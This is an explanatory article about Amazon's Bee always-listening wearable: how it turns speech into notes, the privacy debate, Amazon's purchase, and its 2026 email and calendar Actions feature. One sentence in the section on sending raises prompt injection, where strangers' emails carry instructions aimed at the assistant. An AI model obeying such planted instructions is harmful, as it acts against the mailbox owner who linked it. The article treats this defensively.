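# Amazon's Bee wearable and its move from note-taking to proactive help

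## What the Bee wearable is and how it turns speech into notes

Bee is a small microphone that people wear on the wrist or clip to clothing. It captures the conversations around its owner, and software turns them into transcripts, summaries and to-do lists in a phone app. Amazon bought the startup behind it in 2025. In January 2026 it showed the $50 device at CES, the consumer technology fair in Las Vegas, along with Actions, a feature that drafts emails and calendar invitations from what people have said. According to The Star's *Amazon has big hopes for wearable AI*, a Bloomberg report from the show, some people were wary of Amazon owning an always-listening accessory. Two earlier AI gadgets, the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1, had flopped because of bugs, poor battery life and the lack of any feature that beat a smartphone, and Amazon had dropped its own Halo health wristband in 2023.

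### One button and a green light

The model at CES was the Bee Pioneer, which costs $49.99 and ships only within the United States. Bee lists two microphones, one button, an LED and a USB-C port for charging. The Pioneer has no screen, camera or loudspeaker, so almost everything the owner reads or hears comes through the phone. When the owner holds down the button to ask a question, the confirming beep comes from the phone, according to Bee's *Pioneer Hardware Interactions*. The battery has so little to power that it lasts up to seven days on a charge, or "160+ hours", though Bee doesn't separate hours of capture from hours on standby.

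Pressing the button once starts capture, and pressing it again stops it. The LED glows green during capture and turns off when it ends. A double press immediately processes the current conversation, though the owner can change the settings so that it bookmarks the conversation instead. Holding the button lets the owner ask the app's assistant a question or, with another setting, dictate a voice note.

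If the owner forgets to press the button, the Pioneer stops by default after 15 minutes of silence. Bee's *Troubleshooting* explains how to extend this limit to as much as 24 hours. In a busy office or a room with the television on, the timer may never run out.

News reports often describe Bee as "always-listening", meaning that once it is on, it captures all nearby speech without waiting for a spoken command. The "always" is only partly right, because the Pioneer has an off button and captures nothing when it is off. It has no wake word, so after one press it sends all speech within range for processing, whether or not anyone is addressing it. The microphones on Amazon's Echo smart speaker normally stay on all day unless somebody presses the microphone-off button, but the speaker only checks the sound for acoustic patterns that match its wake word, such as "Alexa". According to Amazon, the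 Echo starts streaming audio to the company's servers after a match. A green light on the Pioneer means that it is capturing, while a red light on an Echo means that the microphone has no power.

### From sound to searchable notes

Bee's developer pages set out exactly what a finished conversation file contains, but Bee has published less about how audio becomes that file, so some of that process has to be inferred.

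The Pioneer first sends sound from its microphones to the owner's phone. According to Bee's documentation, the owner pairs the device with an iPhone or a recent Android phone, and its two microphones filter out background noise. Bee does not describe how the sound reaches the phone. Wearables of this kind normally compress it and send it over Bluetooth, and the Pioneer probably does the same.

The phone sends the data to servers. Transcripts, summaries and the rest are made there inside "secure compute units", according to Bee's notes for its command-line tool, which owners can use to export their data. In AI Engineer's *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent* (2026), a published conference talk, Steve Korshakov of Bee says the phone connects to those servers, checks what software they run, and then gives them an encryption key. According to Bee's product page, models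 small enough to run locally are still in testing.

Speech recognition software on the server produces the transcript. During a conversation, the system sends out short snippets of text, and Bee's *Realtime Sync* shows that each one includes a speaker label and a conversation identifier. The finished file adds a start and end time for every line. It also has a "realtime" field, set to "false" in Bee's sample, which hints that the system processes the audio again, more slowly, after the live pass. If so, the system would have to keep the audio a little longer than live transcription requires, but Bee's notes don't explain the field.

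Speaker identification means working out which person said which words. Bee does not publish its method, but Google's *Who said what?* (2022) describes a common approach, which Google's Recorder app uses to label speakers. The software converts each stretch of speech by a single person into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures how the voice sounds. It then groups similar embeddings and gives each group a label. Recorder does this on the phone and deletes the embeddings after labeling the speakers.

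Grouping can separate one voice from another, but to name a speaker, the software needs a known voice to match or a person to type in the name. Bee has a known voice only for its owner, who trains the app on their own speech during setup. Other people get generic labels such as "Speaker 2", or sometimes just "Unknown", as in all three lines that Bee's *Agentic Now* prints from a 40-minute conversation in February 2026.

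A language model, software that generates text from the text it receives, then writes a title, a short summary and a longer one. Bee documents these outputs. Korshakov adds that Bee runs many kinds of models on its own servers because unencrypted data must not leave them, but doesn't name any. Claude and Codex appear on Bee's developer pages only as outside assistants that an owner can connect to the finished notes. *Hands-on with Bee, Amazon's latest AI wearable* reports that the app also breaks a recording into segments, while many rival note-takers offer one overview or a raw transcript.

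The app also summarizes whole days. When Android Authority looked at an early Bee at CES 2025, the app had summarized a co-founder's day with a sentence about media schedules and partner meetings, a count of seven conversations, and a map of the trip from San Francisco to Las Vegas.

The software also extracts facts and tasks. Facts are statements about the owner, which Bee says include preferences, relationships, work projects and commitments. Each fact is marked "confirmed" or "pending" in the owner's files. Tasks become to-dos, with an alarm time if one applies. How the software identifies facts and tasks can again only be inferred. Omi, which makes a comparable wearable, is more open about how its software works. The software first tests whether a conversation is worth saving, then writes the title and overview. It checks new tasks against those of the past two days to avoid duplicates,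 and it extracts at most four memories from each conversation. Bee's system may well work similarly.

Everything ends up in a store that the owner can search. Bee's *MCP* lists two kinds of search, keyword and semantic. A keyword search finds the exact words, while a semantic search compares meanings, so a question about "the heating" can turn up a conversation in which people only said "boiler". Amazon reports that customers also began asking the app broader questions, such as which commitments they had lost track of.

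Korshakov estimates that one wearer captures about ten million tokens a year. A token is the unit of text that language models process, very roughly three quarters of an English word, so that is about 20,000 words a day, or more than two hours of continuous speech.

### Two minutes outside a library

In an invented example, Ruth, who runs a choir, has had her Pioneer on since lunch. Just after five she meets Tom, who books the choir's hall. He tells her that the boiler has failed and that Thursday's rehearsal will have to move to the upstairs room of the library, at seven. Ruth promises to email the singers that evening. As a bus goes past, Tom mentions that he will miss the next two rehearsals because of a knee operation.

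The audio travels through Ruth's phone to Bee's servers. Two minutes of ordinary talk is about 300 words, or perhaps thirty lines of transcript. Bee matches Ruth's lines to the voice she trained during setup. Tom's lines appear under "Speaker 2", except for the sentence with the bus in it, which is labeled "Unknown". After saying goodbye, Ruth double-presses the button, and the conversation's status changes from "processing" to "processed". The app shows a title, something like "Choir rehearsal moves to library", with a summary below it. It also suggests a to-do, "Email singers about Thursday", which Ruth can accept or dismiss, and adds to her pending facts that she runs a choir.

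| Part of the conversation | What happens to it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The sound of the voices and the bus | Bee deletes it after processing | Bee's stated policy |
| The words | They stay in the transcript, with speaker labels and times | Bee's file format |
| The place | The file keeps an address and map coordinates | Bee's file format |
| The new room and Ruth's promise | They go into the summary and the to-do | Bee's file format, applied to this case |
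| Tom's knee operation | It stays in the transcript and probably reaches the summary | Inference |
| Ruth's voice profile | Bee must keep some form of it to recognise her next time | Inference |
| Tom's voice profile, if the software makes one | Unclear; Google's Recorder deletes such data after labelling | Inference from a similar system |
| Tone of voice | It goes with the audio, unless the software has first turned it into a note about mood | Inference; The Star reports that Bee can detect a speaker's mood |

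Deleting the audio protects Ruth and Tom, but it also makes transcription errors harder to correct. Suppose the speech recognition software had turned "seven" into "eleven". The summary would repeat the mistake, and so would any email the software drafted from it. The app lets Ruth edit summaries and facts, but with no recording to check them against, she would have to rely on her own memory of what Tom said.

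Bee stores the written notes until Ruth deletes them, at least under the terms that came with her Pioneer. Since October 2026, new customers without a paid subscription get 14 days of storage and no transcripts. Bee lets people who bought a Pioneer before October 15 keep the features they had.

### Help without a request, and the key to a mailbox

If Ruth opens the app on Thursday and searches for the time of the rehearsal, she is using it as a notebook. Proactive assistance is help that software offers or prepares without being asked, and it comes in degrees. The suggested to-do is a mild form, because she can dismiss it at a glance. Writing an email to the singers for her to approve goes further, and sending it without her approval goes further still. If the software can draft the email unprompted but isn't allowed to send it, Ruth has a chance to catch an error such as "eleven" before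 anybody else sees it.

To draft the email in her mailbox, the software needs access to her account. With services such as Gmail, she can normally grant this without handing over her password. The app sends her to a Google page that lists the permissions it is requesting. If she agrees, Google issues the app a token (here a digital key, unrelated to the units of text above), which works for the listed purposes until it expires or she withdraws it. The list matters because permission to read the inbox is separate from permission to create a draft and gives the app much more access.

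Sesame (2026), a company with a comparable assistant, says that when connected to Google, its assistant can search and read emails, look up contacts, and draft and send messages with the owner's approval. It can also view calendar events, including those on calendars shared with the owner, and create, change or delete them. Google Cloud's *Extend the assistant with actions* describes a similar process for a workplace assistant, in which the user authorises calendar access once and can edit an email draft that the assistant has written.

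Bee describes its own permissions more loosely. Its product page offers links to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts, and describes the Gmail link as a way to "manage and interact with your emails". Other pages show that this includes reading them. *Your personal wearable AI*, the company's home page, advertises that the mail connection finds what is important in a person's email and suggests follow-ups, and Bee's daily summary file has sections for the day's email and calendar. If Ruth connected her account only to save typing one message to the choir, the same permission would let the software read the singers' replies and anything else that arrives in her inbox.

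## Before CES 2026: the startup, its first device and the sale to Amazon

Ethan Sutin first tried to build a personal AI in 2016, with a chat app called Olabot that asked people questions to learn about them. In Latent Space's *Bee AI*, a podcast interview from February 2025, he recalls that a few users, mostly teenagers, enjoyed answering, but most people didn't want to spend the time. The language software of 2016 also couldn't hold a convincing conversation. His company switched to Squad, an app for watching videos with friends, where he worked with Maria de Lourdes Zollo. Twitter bought Squad, and they helped launch Spaces, Twitter's live audio feature. They left before Elon Musk took over.

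Bee's founders returned to personal AI shortly before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Their company, Bluush Inc., was incorporated in 2022 according to ETCentric's *Amazon Buying Startup Bee, Maker of the Pioneer AI Bracelet*, although GeekWire puts the founding in 2024.

Their first version was a phone app. It had a milder form of Olabot's problem, because the owner still had to remember to turn it on. Continuous listening also tied up the phone's microphone, and every incoming call interrupted it. Sutin says these problems led them to develop a separate device, and that the name Bee comes from "ambient".

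The first prototype had a camera. Zollo told Bloomberg in January 2026 that it was too expensive for a startup, according to The Star. She did not cite privacy as a reason, and she still expects room for other devices with cameras.

Bee raised $7 million in seed funding in 2024. Exor, the Agnelli family's investment company, led the round, and FinSMEs' *Bee Raises $7M in Seed Funding* lists Greycroft, New Wave VC, Banana Capital and Brian Bedol as the other investors. ETCentric, citing Bloomberg, gives a total of roughly $8.5 million. But AI Engineer's *Bee, Amazon* notes that the $7 million included $1.5 million raised earlier, so the higher figure may count that money twice.

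Even then the founders wanted more than a note-taker. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon buys wearable AI device maker Bee for an undisclosed sum* (2025) recounts that, around the time of the funding round, Zollo told TechCrunch about a plan for a "cloud mirror" of the owner's phone, which would have access to email and social media accounts and could send messages on the owner's behalf. The conversation notes were ready first, but by February 2025 Bee's assistant could also search a linked Gmail account and Google Calendar, and Sutin was calling the notes the "base capture layer".

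### What Humane and Rabbit had taught the industry

The Humane AI Pin was a badge with a camera and a small projector that displayed text on the wearer's palm. The Rabbit R1 was a handheld device with a screen. Expectations were high when both shipped in 2024, but reviewers disliked them. Humane dropped the Pin about a year before CES 2026, according to LexisNexis' *CES 2026* (2026). Rabbit was still in business when Amazon bought Bee.

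In Sutin's view, the two companies went wrong by trying to create a new hardware platform while the phone was still dominant, as it would be for perhaps five more years. A device that replaces the phone has to do many things well from the first day. It needs a way to show results and enough battery to run everything, and its owner will compare every function with a phone that already works.

Bee used the phone's screen and left most of the computing to servers, which kept its price down to $49.99. Humane originally charged $699 for the Pin (Oreskovic, 2025, *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable*) and later cut the price to $499, while the R1 cost $199. Bee also had only one main function, and owners still had their phones if it worked badly.

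The flops had also strengthened the view that most AI gadgets should just be apps, according to Android Authority's *I tried a new AI wearable at CES 2025* (2025). The founders replied that listening all day would drain a phone's battery. They offered an Apple Watch app that needed no Bee hardware, but calls interrupted that too, and the watch needed charging every day. Zollo said that watch users often bought the device after a couple of days. He had an interest in saying so, but the watch app's drawbacks are a plausible reason to buy one.

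SiliconANGLE attributes Bee's apparently greater success to its low price. In July 2025, Bee said on its website that "high demand" had caused a backlog and promised to resume shipping in September. A small startup can run out of stock without selling many devices, so the backlog is weak evidence of popularity.

### The Pioneer's first year with reviewers

Bee showed the Pioneer at CES in January 2025. Reports disagree about whether buyers had to pay for a subscription. TechCrunch's Amanda Silberling, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Amazon AI Privacy Panic* (2025), listed a $19 monthly fee on top of the purchase price. But Brecher (2025), in *Amazon acquires Bee, maker of budget-friendly AI wearable without mandatory subscription*, wrote that the wristband worked without a subscription, and Retail Dive described the subscription as still planned. Bee now says that early buyers won't be charged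 for the features they get to keep. The $19 fee was probably either planned or optional, and owners didn't need to pay it for the basic service.

The reports from the show are based on short demonstrations. TechRadar's *I can’t decide if I love or hate this always-listening AI assistant* (2025) describes five minutes with Bee. Its reporter, Hamish Hector, thought the summaries could help on days full of meetings but wasn't sure about wearing the device for the five days a proper test would take. Android Authority's reporter was impressed by the idea but dismissed a detailed summary of Sutin's day as "AI slop". The founders promised Android support within weeks, but a year later BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* reported that Bee still didn't have it.

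Victoria Song of The Verge wore a Bee for a month in early 2025. Her article, which Digitpatrox reposted as *Bee review*, is the most detailed of that year's tests, partly because she compared the app's account of a day with her own diary.

Bee did best with meetings. After a demonstration of a machine that prints foundation makeup, the app gave Song the main points and some prices she had forgotten, though it got the product's name wrong. The battery lasted three to seven days, depending on how often she muted the device.

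The app did badly for the rest of that day. Song took a bus home, but the app described her driving with a friend and hearing a "rocky sound" that might mean trouble with the car. It also told her to check urgently on a patient in Louisiana, whom another passenger may have been discussing. At dinner it confused her with her friend and with the waiter. Sutin had said that owners could teach the app the voices of people close to them, and Song tried labeling the speakers but soon tired of it. Only one of the day's five suggested to-dos was helpful.

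The software also mistook broadcasts for real conversation. After Song, who isn't a teacher, watched an episode of *Abbott Elementary*, a sitcom about a Philadelphia school, the app suggested that she follow news of a transit strike because it could affect her students' journeys. It also turned a Kendrick Lamar song called "tv off" into an acquaintance named Kendra Montesha, who liked mustard and turning off televisions. The likely cause is that the microphones pick up a voice from a loudspeaker much as they do a voice across the table, and the transcript contains little to distinguish the two. Zollo told Song that Bee was working on "liveness detection" to tell them apart. In the meantime, Song muted the device or wore headphones.

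The to-do about imaginary students was easy to recognize as a mistake, but other to-dos took more work to check. The app told Song to file a claim in a legal settlement with the parking company ParkMobile, and supplied a notice number. The lawsuit was real, but she searched four inboxes and never found an email about it. She also found transcripts of a photographer's private conversation near the device, which she thought she had disconnected. The app missed a sensitive exchange with a friend that filled several paragraphs of her diary, because it took place by text message.

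Song still called Bee technically the most successful AI wearable she had tried. Al-Sibai retold the review for Futurism under a headline harsher than that verdict, *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You*.

Larry Magid was happier with Bee after wearing it much of the time for a few weeks, he writes in his Mercury News column *Wearing a device that listens to everything you say and hear*. One Sunday's summary included almost everything that had happened that day. Most of the facts the app had gathered were correct, including a birth date and the names of medicines, but some were wrong, and a few times the software treated television dialogue as personal conversation. Sutin told Magid that an update would soon fix this. Magid enjoyed the device but found the amount of detail "creepy".

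Another owner, a commenter quoted by Security Boulevard, wore Bee for two months and found that it was mostly "telling me things I already knew", a problem that better transcription wouldn't fix. The Latent Space host known as Swyx wore one every day and praised it, but the hosts introduced themselves as friends of the company.

None of these reviewers counted errors, so their reviews don't provide a failure rate. Song and Magid independently ran into the problem with television, and the founders acknowledged it to each of them.

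Bee also listened by default then, and wearers pressed the button to mute it, not to start it as they did later. A red light meant that Bee was muted, which confused a table of journalists at a happy hour that Song attended.

### The sale

Zollo announced on LinkedIn on July 22, 2025 that Amazon was buying Bee. Amazon confirmed the deal but didn't disclose the price. The companies had signed the agreement but not completed it, and a spokeswoman wouldn't discuss Amazon's motives, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Moves Into AI Wearables With Bee Deal*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo, explained the purchase at CES six months later. He said that generative AI and the launch of Alexa+, the company's new voice assistant, had made it a good time to try wearables again, and that Zollo's team had impressed Amazon.

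All of Bee's employees received job offers, and they joined Amazon in September as a team of eight. In her announcement, Zollo had thanked Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business. Bensinger, in *Amazon to buy startup focused on AI wearables*, took this as a sign that Bee would join Panay's group.

Bee said in its privacy policy at the time of the sale that it didn't save audio or use it to train AI, and that customers could delete their data at any time. It also planned to capture only the voices of people who had consented, and to let owners set limits by topic or place, such as having the device switch itself off in a bedroom. SiliconANGLE found no sign that the consent feature was in use yet.

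Amazon's assurances were more general. It told GeekWire that it designs products to protect customers' privacy and that this approach "would of course apply to Bee". It also promised to give users more control. SiliconANGLE pointed out that Amazon had not committed to the rule against storing audio. Bee made that commitment itself, writing on its website after the announcement that it had never stored recordings and that "this hasn't changed".

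### Why some people were wary

Leo Laporte, a veteran technology podcaster, interviewed Bee's founders for a show in February 2025, according to TWiT's *The Future of Personal AI*. When the sale became public, he deleted his account and six months of data, and called the outcome disappointing "but to be expected".

Another commenter quoted by Security Boulevard questioned how much the promise about audio protected users. A company could transcribe speech, extract keywords that reveal a person's interests, and delete the sound. It could then sell what it had learned while truthfully saying that it stored no recordings. The commenter had no evidence that Bee did this, but the logic is sound. Bee kept transcripts, and for most purposes a searchable transcript is more useful to a company than the audio.

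Zollo had told Song that Bee never sold user data and shared it only with the companies whose AI models it used. BGR later found that Bee's September 2025 privacy notice described wider sharing. The notice said Bee hadn't sold personal information in the previous year but had "shared" limited data with advertisers so that users would see more relevant ads. This could mean data about visits to Bee's website, which companies commonly share, rather than anything from conversations.

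Most of the mistrust came from Amazon's history with voice recordings. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that thousands of Amazon workers were listening to Alexa clips to improve the assistant. Some of them said they often heard clips that seemed to have started without a wake word, according to MacRumors' *Thousands of Amazon Employees Listen to Alexa Requests for Improvement Purposes* (2019). Amazon replied that its speakers check for the wake word. After the backlash, it let customers opt out of human review.

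In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over children's Alexa recordings. The agency accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings and location data for years, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Amazon Echo Studio*. Amazon settled without admitting to breaking the law. In a separate case that year, the agency ordered $5.8 million in refunds because employees and contractors had been able to view footage from customers' Ring security cameras.

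Amazon defended its privacy record in July 2025 by saying that it had been a "strong steward" of customer data and had never been in the business of selling personal information to others. But the two 2023 cases were about how long Amazon kept data and who inside the company could see it, not about selling it. Those questions also apply to stored transcripts. Amazon also says that Alexa customers can delete their voice history, choose how long it is kept and decide whether people may review it, but bystanders have no such settings for what someone else's Bee captures.

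Another worry was that Amazon might discontinue Bee, as it had its Halo health-tracking wristband. Amazon launched Halo in August 2020, announced in April 2023 that it was ending the product, and stopped supporting it that July. CNBC, as cited by ETCentric, linked the decision to a broader round of cost-cutting. If Amazon dropped Bee and shut down its servers, owners could be left with a wristband that does almost nothing.

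In March 2025, four months before the Bee deal, Amazon withdrew a setting that had let owners of some Echo models stop their voice recordings from going to the cloud. It told customers that Alexa's new generative AI features needed the computing power of its servers. Owners could still tell Amazon not to save the recordings, but the audio had to go to the cloud first. Bee's founders, by contrast, had told reviewers that winter that they hoped to make a version of Bee that would run entirely on the owner's phone.

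## January 2026: email and calendar actions shown at CES

On January 5, 2026, the day before CES opened, Zollo published Bee's first public update since the sale. Her post on Amazon's website describes four features. Actions prepares emails and invitations the owner mentions in conversation. Daily Insights looks for patterns in the owner's moods and relationships. Voice Notes saves thoughts the owner dictates, and Templates arranges a summary to suit the occasion, such as a lecture or a sales meeting.

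Reports disagreed about which of these features people could already use. GeekWire (2026) wrote that Bee had shipped four major features in 90 days, but named only three, leaving out Templates. Engadget's *Bee has been busy since its acquisition by Amazon last year* (2026) counted all four as shipped. T3's *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'* (2026) said Actions was still on its way.

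Actions, Daily Insights and Voice Notes were available during CES, but Bee had only promised Templates. Zollo's post describes the first three in the present tense and says that Templates "will deliver" summaries. Amazon (2026) also used the future tense for Templates in its roundup of CES announcements. T3 probably misread Bloomberg's interview with Zollo, its source for Actions, because Bloomberg had called the feature "recent". In February, Bee's App Store listing included "actions" among the app's functions but didn't mention templates. Conversation templates were available by October, when Bee included them in its new subscription.

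Even the three finished features probably didn't reach every owner. Bee offered Android users an early version of the app with summaries, suggested to-dos and the chat assistant, but said on its product page that it wasn't actively supporting that version. Actions wasn't among the listed Android features, so it was probably available only to iPhone owners.

Bee had connected to Gmail since its startup years. By the time of the sale, the app's recommendations could also draw on the owner's contacts, photos and locations, according to TechRadar's *If you felt like Amazon could eavesdrop on you before*. The software had mainly used this access to read data, but Actions also let it write. This was closer to what Zollo had promised when she announced the sale, saying that joining Amazon would help bring "truly personal, agentic AI" to more customers, according to Roth's *Amazon buys Bee AI wearable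 that listens to everything you say*. The industry uses "agentic" to describe software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

### From a remark to a draft

Bee has described what Actions produces but not how it works. Companies with similar assistants have published more about how theirs work, and the task determines most of the steps.

The owner starts by linking a Gmail account and a calendar in the app. AllMind's *Amazon unveils Bee, a Wearable AI Companion, at CES 2026* (2026) also lists phone contacts and Apple Health as sources Bee can use.

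The software then has to find a commitment in the transcript. "I'll send you the budget tonight" is an easy case. "Somebody should send them the budget" doesn't commit anyone, and "we must have lunch sometime" is usually a way of saying goodbye. Bee's founders told Mashable in 2025 that even a to-do list was harder to produce than it looked, because the assistant had to decide which tasks were important enough to include. The standard should be higher for an email, because an unnecessary one bothers the recipient as well as the owner.

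Bee also has to identify who made a promise, because if it confuses two speakers, it may draft an email in which the owner offers to do a colleague's work. Actions makes the voice training worth doing, even though Amazon says in its post that Bee needs "no setup, no training".

Bee then needs the recipient's email address, because people refer to each other by first name. It can look in Google Contacts, and it also keeps its own record of the people in the owner's life. Bee's developer page, *Your AI, your memory*, gives "Who is John and how do I know him?" as a sample question. AllMind calls this record a knowledge graph, meaning a store of people, places and things and the connections between them. Granola, which makes a note-taking app with a similar feature, says its software also consults relevant Gmail messages when it drafts an email.

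To schedule a meeting, the software has to convert words such as "tomorrow" into a date. It can do this because Bee's conversation files include the time of each line. Granola's software also checks the owner's calendar to find a free time and avoid creating the same event twice. Bee has access to the calendar and could do the same.

A language model can then write the email or fill in the invitation. Google Cloud's *Add Google Calendar and Gmail actions* lists what its workplace assistant needs for a calendar event. Attendees' email addresses are required. The assistant defaults to 30 minutes and the user's own time zone if the user doesn't specify them. It asks for any missing details, then asks the user to confirm.

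The effect of confirming depends on the kind of action. A draft email stays in the owner's mailbox until somebody sends it. But when a user of Google Cloud's assistant approves an event, the assistant immediately adds it to the calendar and emails the other attendees.

### "Next Friday at four"

Suppose Ruth, the choir leader from the earlier example, is talking to Anna, the choir's pianist. It is Wednesday, January 14, 2026, and Ruth's Pioneer is on. Ruth says, "Let's sit down with Chris next Friday at four and sort out the spring program." Anna agrees.

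The speech recognition software transcribes every word correctly. The language model correctly detects that the two of them have agreed to a meeting and titles the event "Spring program", but it still has to fill in the rest of the invitation.

| Part of the invitation | What Ruth said | What the software has to decide | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guest | "Let's" | Who the other speaker is | Ruth has never labeled Anna's voice, so the transcript says "Speaker 2" |
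| Second guest | "Chris" | Which Chris, and at which address | Ruth knows Chris Boyle, the choir's treasurer, and Chris Mather, her former boss |
| Date | "next Friday" | January 16 or January 23 | English speakers use the phrase for both |
| Start | "four" | Morning or afternoon | Little, since few choirs meet at 4 a.m. |
| Length | Nothing | A default | Half an hour may be too short |
| Place | Nothing | Whether to leave it blank | The software may put in the place where they were talking |

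Context can help the software work out which Chris Ruth means. If Chris Boyle comes up in most of her conversations about the choir, he is a reasonable choice. But if the software goes by recent email, and Ruth has just asked Chris Mather for a reference, it will pick the wrong man. Spelling doesn't help either, because Chris and Kris sound the same.

The date is harder, because some people use "next Friday" for the coming Friday, January 16, and others for the one after. Ruth's calendar would help if she were busy on one of those afternoons. If she is free on both, the software can only guess or ask, and asking is better. But an assistant that asks about every detail would soon be more trouble than typing the invitation, so its designers have to choose how probable a guess must be before the software fills in a field without asking.

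If the software guesses, Ruth's phone shows an invitation for Friday, January 16, from 4:00 to 4:30 p.m., with Anna and Chris Mather as guests. It looks as tidy as a correct one. She has a fair chance of noticing the mistakes if the screen shows the full date, both surnames and the email addresses, but she will probably approve the invitation if it shows only "Chris, Friday, 4 p.m."

The harm depends on what else is in the invitation. Chris Mather would be puzzled by a meeting about a choir and would decline. But many invitations include a description, which a language model might write from the conversation. If Ruth and Anna had been discussing whether to replace a soloist, the wrong Chris could learn about it, and so could the soloist if the software added her as a guest because her name was mentioned.

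Ruth could avoid most of this by using Voice Notes. Bee's *Just speak naturally, no special commands needed* suggests that owners summarize the key points aloud after a conversation. After changing a setting, she could hold down the button on her way home and say "Anna Pratt and Chris Boyle, Friday, January 23, four to five". That would give the software nearly everything it needs and record only her, but she would already have done most of the work of writing the invitation.

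### Whether Bee can send without a tap

Amazon's post says Bee can draft the email, create the invitation "and handle it for you". Zollo told Bloomberg, The Star's source, that from the app "we can take actions on your behalf". Both phrases could describe either software that prepares a message and waits or software that sends it.

Bee's public pages don't answer the question. The product page doesn't describe an approval step, and the help page on features gives no rule about sending. The privacy link on Bee's website leads to Amazon's company-wide *Privacy Notice* (2026), which doesn't set out what Bee may do in a Gmail account.

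The available evidence suggests that the owner has to tap to approve an action, at least for email. A draft is, by definition, unsent. Bee's home page lists only suggested follow-ups for the mail connection, much like the app's to-dos. Zollo also said the actions happen "directly from the app", which suggests that the owner has it open. The evidence is weaker for invitations, because "create the invite" could mean preparing one or putting it on the calendar.

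The permissions Bee requests would show what it can do, though not what it does. Owners see them on Google's consent screen when they link their account, but Bee doesn't publish them. xAI does publish the permissions for its Grok assistant, which also connects to Gmail. Grok always requests permission to search and read email. If an organization's administrators turn on write access, it also requests a broader permission that covers drafts, labels and moving messages to the trash. Sending is listed separately.

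The separation between drafting and sending is partly a matter of Bee's own design. Both Google's broader permission and its narrower one for composing mail also cover sending, so an app that can save drafts in a Gmail account can normally send them too. If Bee saves its drafts in Gmail, only its own software stops it from sending them, and an update could change that without the owner seeing a new request from Google.

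Google requires a security assessment of any app that stores or transmits the most sensitive kinds of Gmail data through servers, and Bee processes its owners' data on servers. The assessment examines how well a company protects the data and wouldn't test whether the assistant had picked the right Chris.

Granola is more explicit about its own feature, warning that drafts "can contain mistakes or miss context" and telling users to review them before confirming. It also says that disconnecting an account stops new actions but doesn't remove existing emails or events. The same is presumably true of Bee, since unlinking an app from Gmail doesn't recall emails already sent.

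A linked inbox also contains text from strangers, some of whom may write instructions aimed at the assistant. This was already a risk when Bee could only read email, but such instructions could do more damage when Bee can also write it.

### Moods, relationships and Rausch's answer

Actions deals with single remarks, while Daily Insights covers weeks or months. Amazon says Daily Insights reports "trends in how you're feeling", changes in relationships and recurring themes, and then recommends personal goals. Its sources include conversations, emails, calendar entries and data from HealthKit, Apple's system for sharing health records between apps. Zollo's examples include how a person tends to respond under stress and commitments made on Mondays that have disappeared by Friday.

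Zollo writes that customers find this the most personal part of Bee, "like a coach who actually knows their life". She gives no figures on how often the insights are right, and owners would have trouble checking them. Ruth can't check a six-week trend in her mood against her memory as easily as she can yesterday's summary, especially as Amazon advertises these insights as patterns she would never notice on her own.

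The data also has gaps that could look like trends. If Bee captured four lunches with Ruth's sister in November and one in December, the software might report that the two are growing apart. They may be, but Ruth may also have left the Pioneer at home, or the sisters may have talked by text message. Her sister may also have asked her to turn it off, in which case the drop would reflect an objection to the device rather than a weaker relationship. A recommended goal such as "make more time for your sister" would do little harm here, but advice about a marriage could do more.

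Bee hasn't explained how the software infers feelings. It could use the words in the transcript, the speaker's tone of voice before the audio is deleted, or both. Bloomberg lists mood detection among the features Bee shares with Halo.

Bloomberg also asked Rausch about headlines on people who had formed overly close bonds with AI agents. "I think it's just about being responsible," he replied. He said that Amazon's responsible AI team and its trust and privacy team had existed for the whole decade it had worked on such products. He added that people had always shared details with Alexa and looked to it for support and humor, so the subject was newer to other companies than to Amazon.

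Rausch's published answer doesn't mention any safeguards, such as a limit on what Bee will say about a relationship or a response to an owner who seems to depend on it. Amazon does, however, have more experience with talking machines in people's homes than almost any other company. The comparison with Alexa is also loose. People mostly spoke to the older Alexa directly, and its replies were fairly brief. Bee hears its owner's conversations with friends and family, and Daily Insights comments on them. An owner could come to trust its comments about those people without having a long chat with it.

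### Bee, Alexa and the devices to come

Zollo called Bee and Alexa "natural complements" in her post. In an interview for TechCrunch's *Why Amazon bought Bee, an AI wearable*, she described them as "complementary friends", with Bee understanding life outside the house and Alexa life inside it. The idea makes commercial sense because Alexa is already widely available, but people don't carry Echo speakers to work. GeekWire puts the number of Alexa-enabled devices at more than 600 million, and TechCrunch reports that Alexa+ can run on 97% of the hardware Amazon has shipped.

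Amazon's other announcements that week made the division less clear. On the same Monday, it released a redesigned Alexa phone app and opened Alexa.com, a web version, to everyone in the Alexa+ early access program. It was also bringing the technology behind Alexa+ to some BMW cars. Rausch told GeekWire that taking Alexa+ further beyond the home would be a big push in 2026, and hinted that new "personal mobile devices" from Amazon would help.

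The assistants' tasks also overlapped. Amazon was advertising Alexa.com as a way to manage calendars while it was presenting Bee's Actions. Users generally have to ask Alexa+ to arrange a meeting, whereas Bee can pick up the arrangement from their conversation with someone else. An obvious next step would be to pass what Bee has heard to Alexa+, which can already book tickets and control a smart home. Amazon declined to tell GeekWire whether it planned to integrate the two, though by November Bee's subscribers could ask Alexa for their Bee to-dos.

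Rausch was vague about the hardware too. When Bloomberg asked whether the wearable would get a makeover, he said it was "certainly an Amazon device and service at this point" and added, "You can imagine what we imagine." Bloomberg took this as a sign that Bee might not remain a separate brand for much longer.

Zollo talked about a "constellation of devices" that a person wears during the day, and she didn't expect any one product to win the whole market. She thought Bee would spread to more accessories, because people have their own taste in what they wear. It did so in October 2026, when Amazon launched a new wristband, the Bee Frontier, and the Bee Eclipse, which attaches magnetically to the back of a phone (Rao, 2026, *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*).

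### Rivals at the show

Bee was one of many AI wearables at CES in Las Vegas. T3 described the devices as would-be "second brains" that listen, summarize and remember everything. Bloomberg noted that several of the new concepts had cameras.

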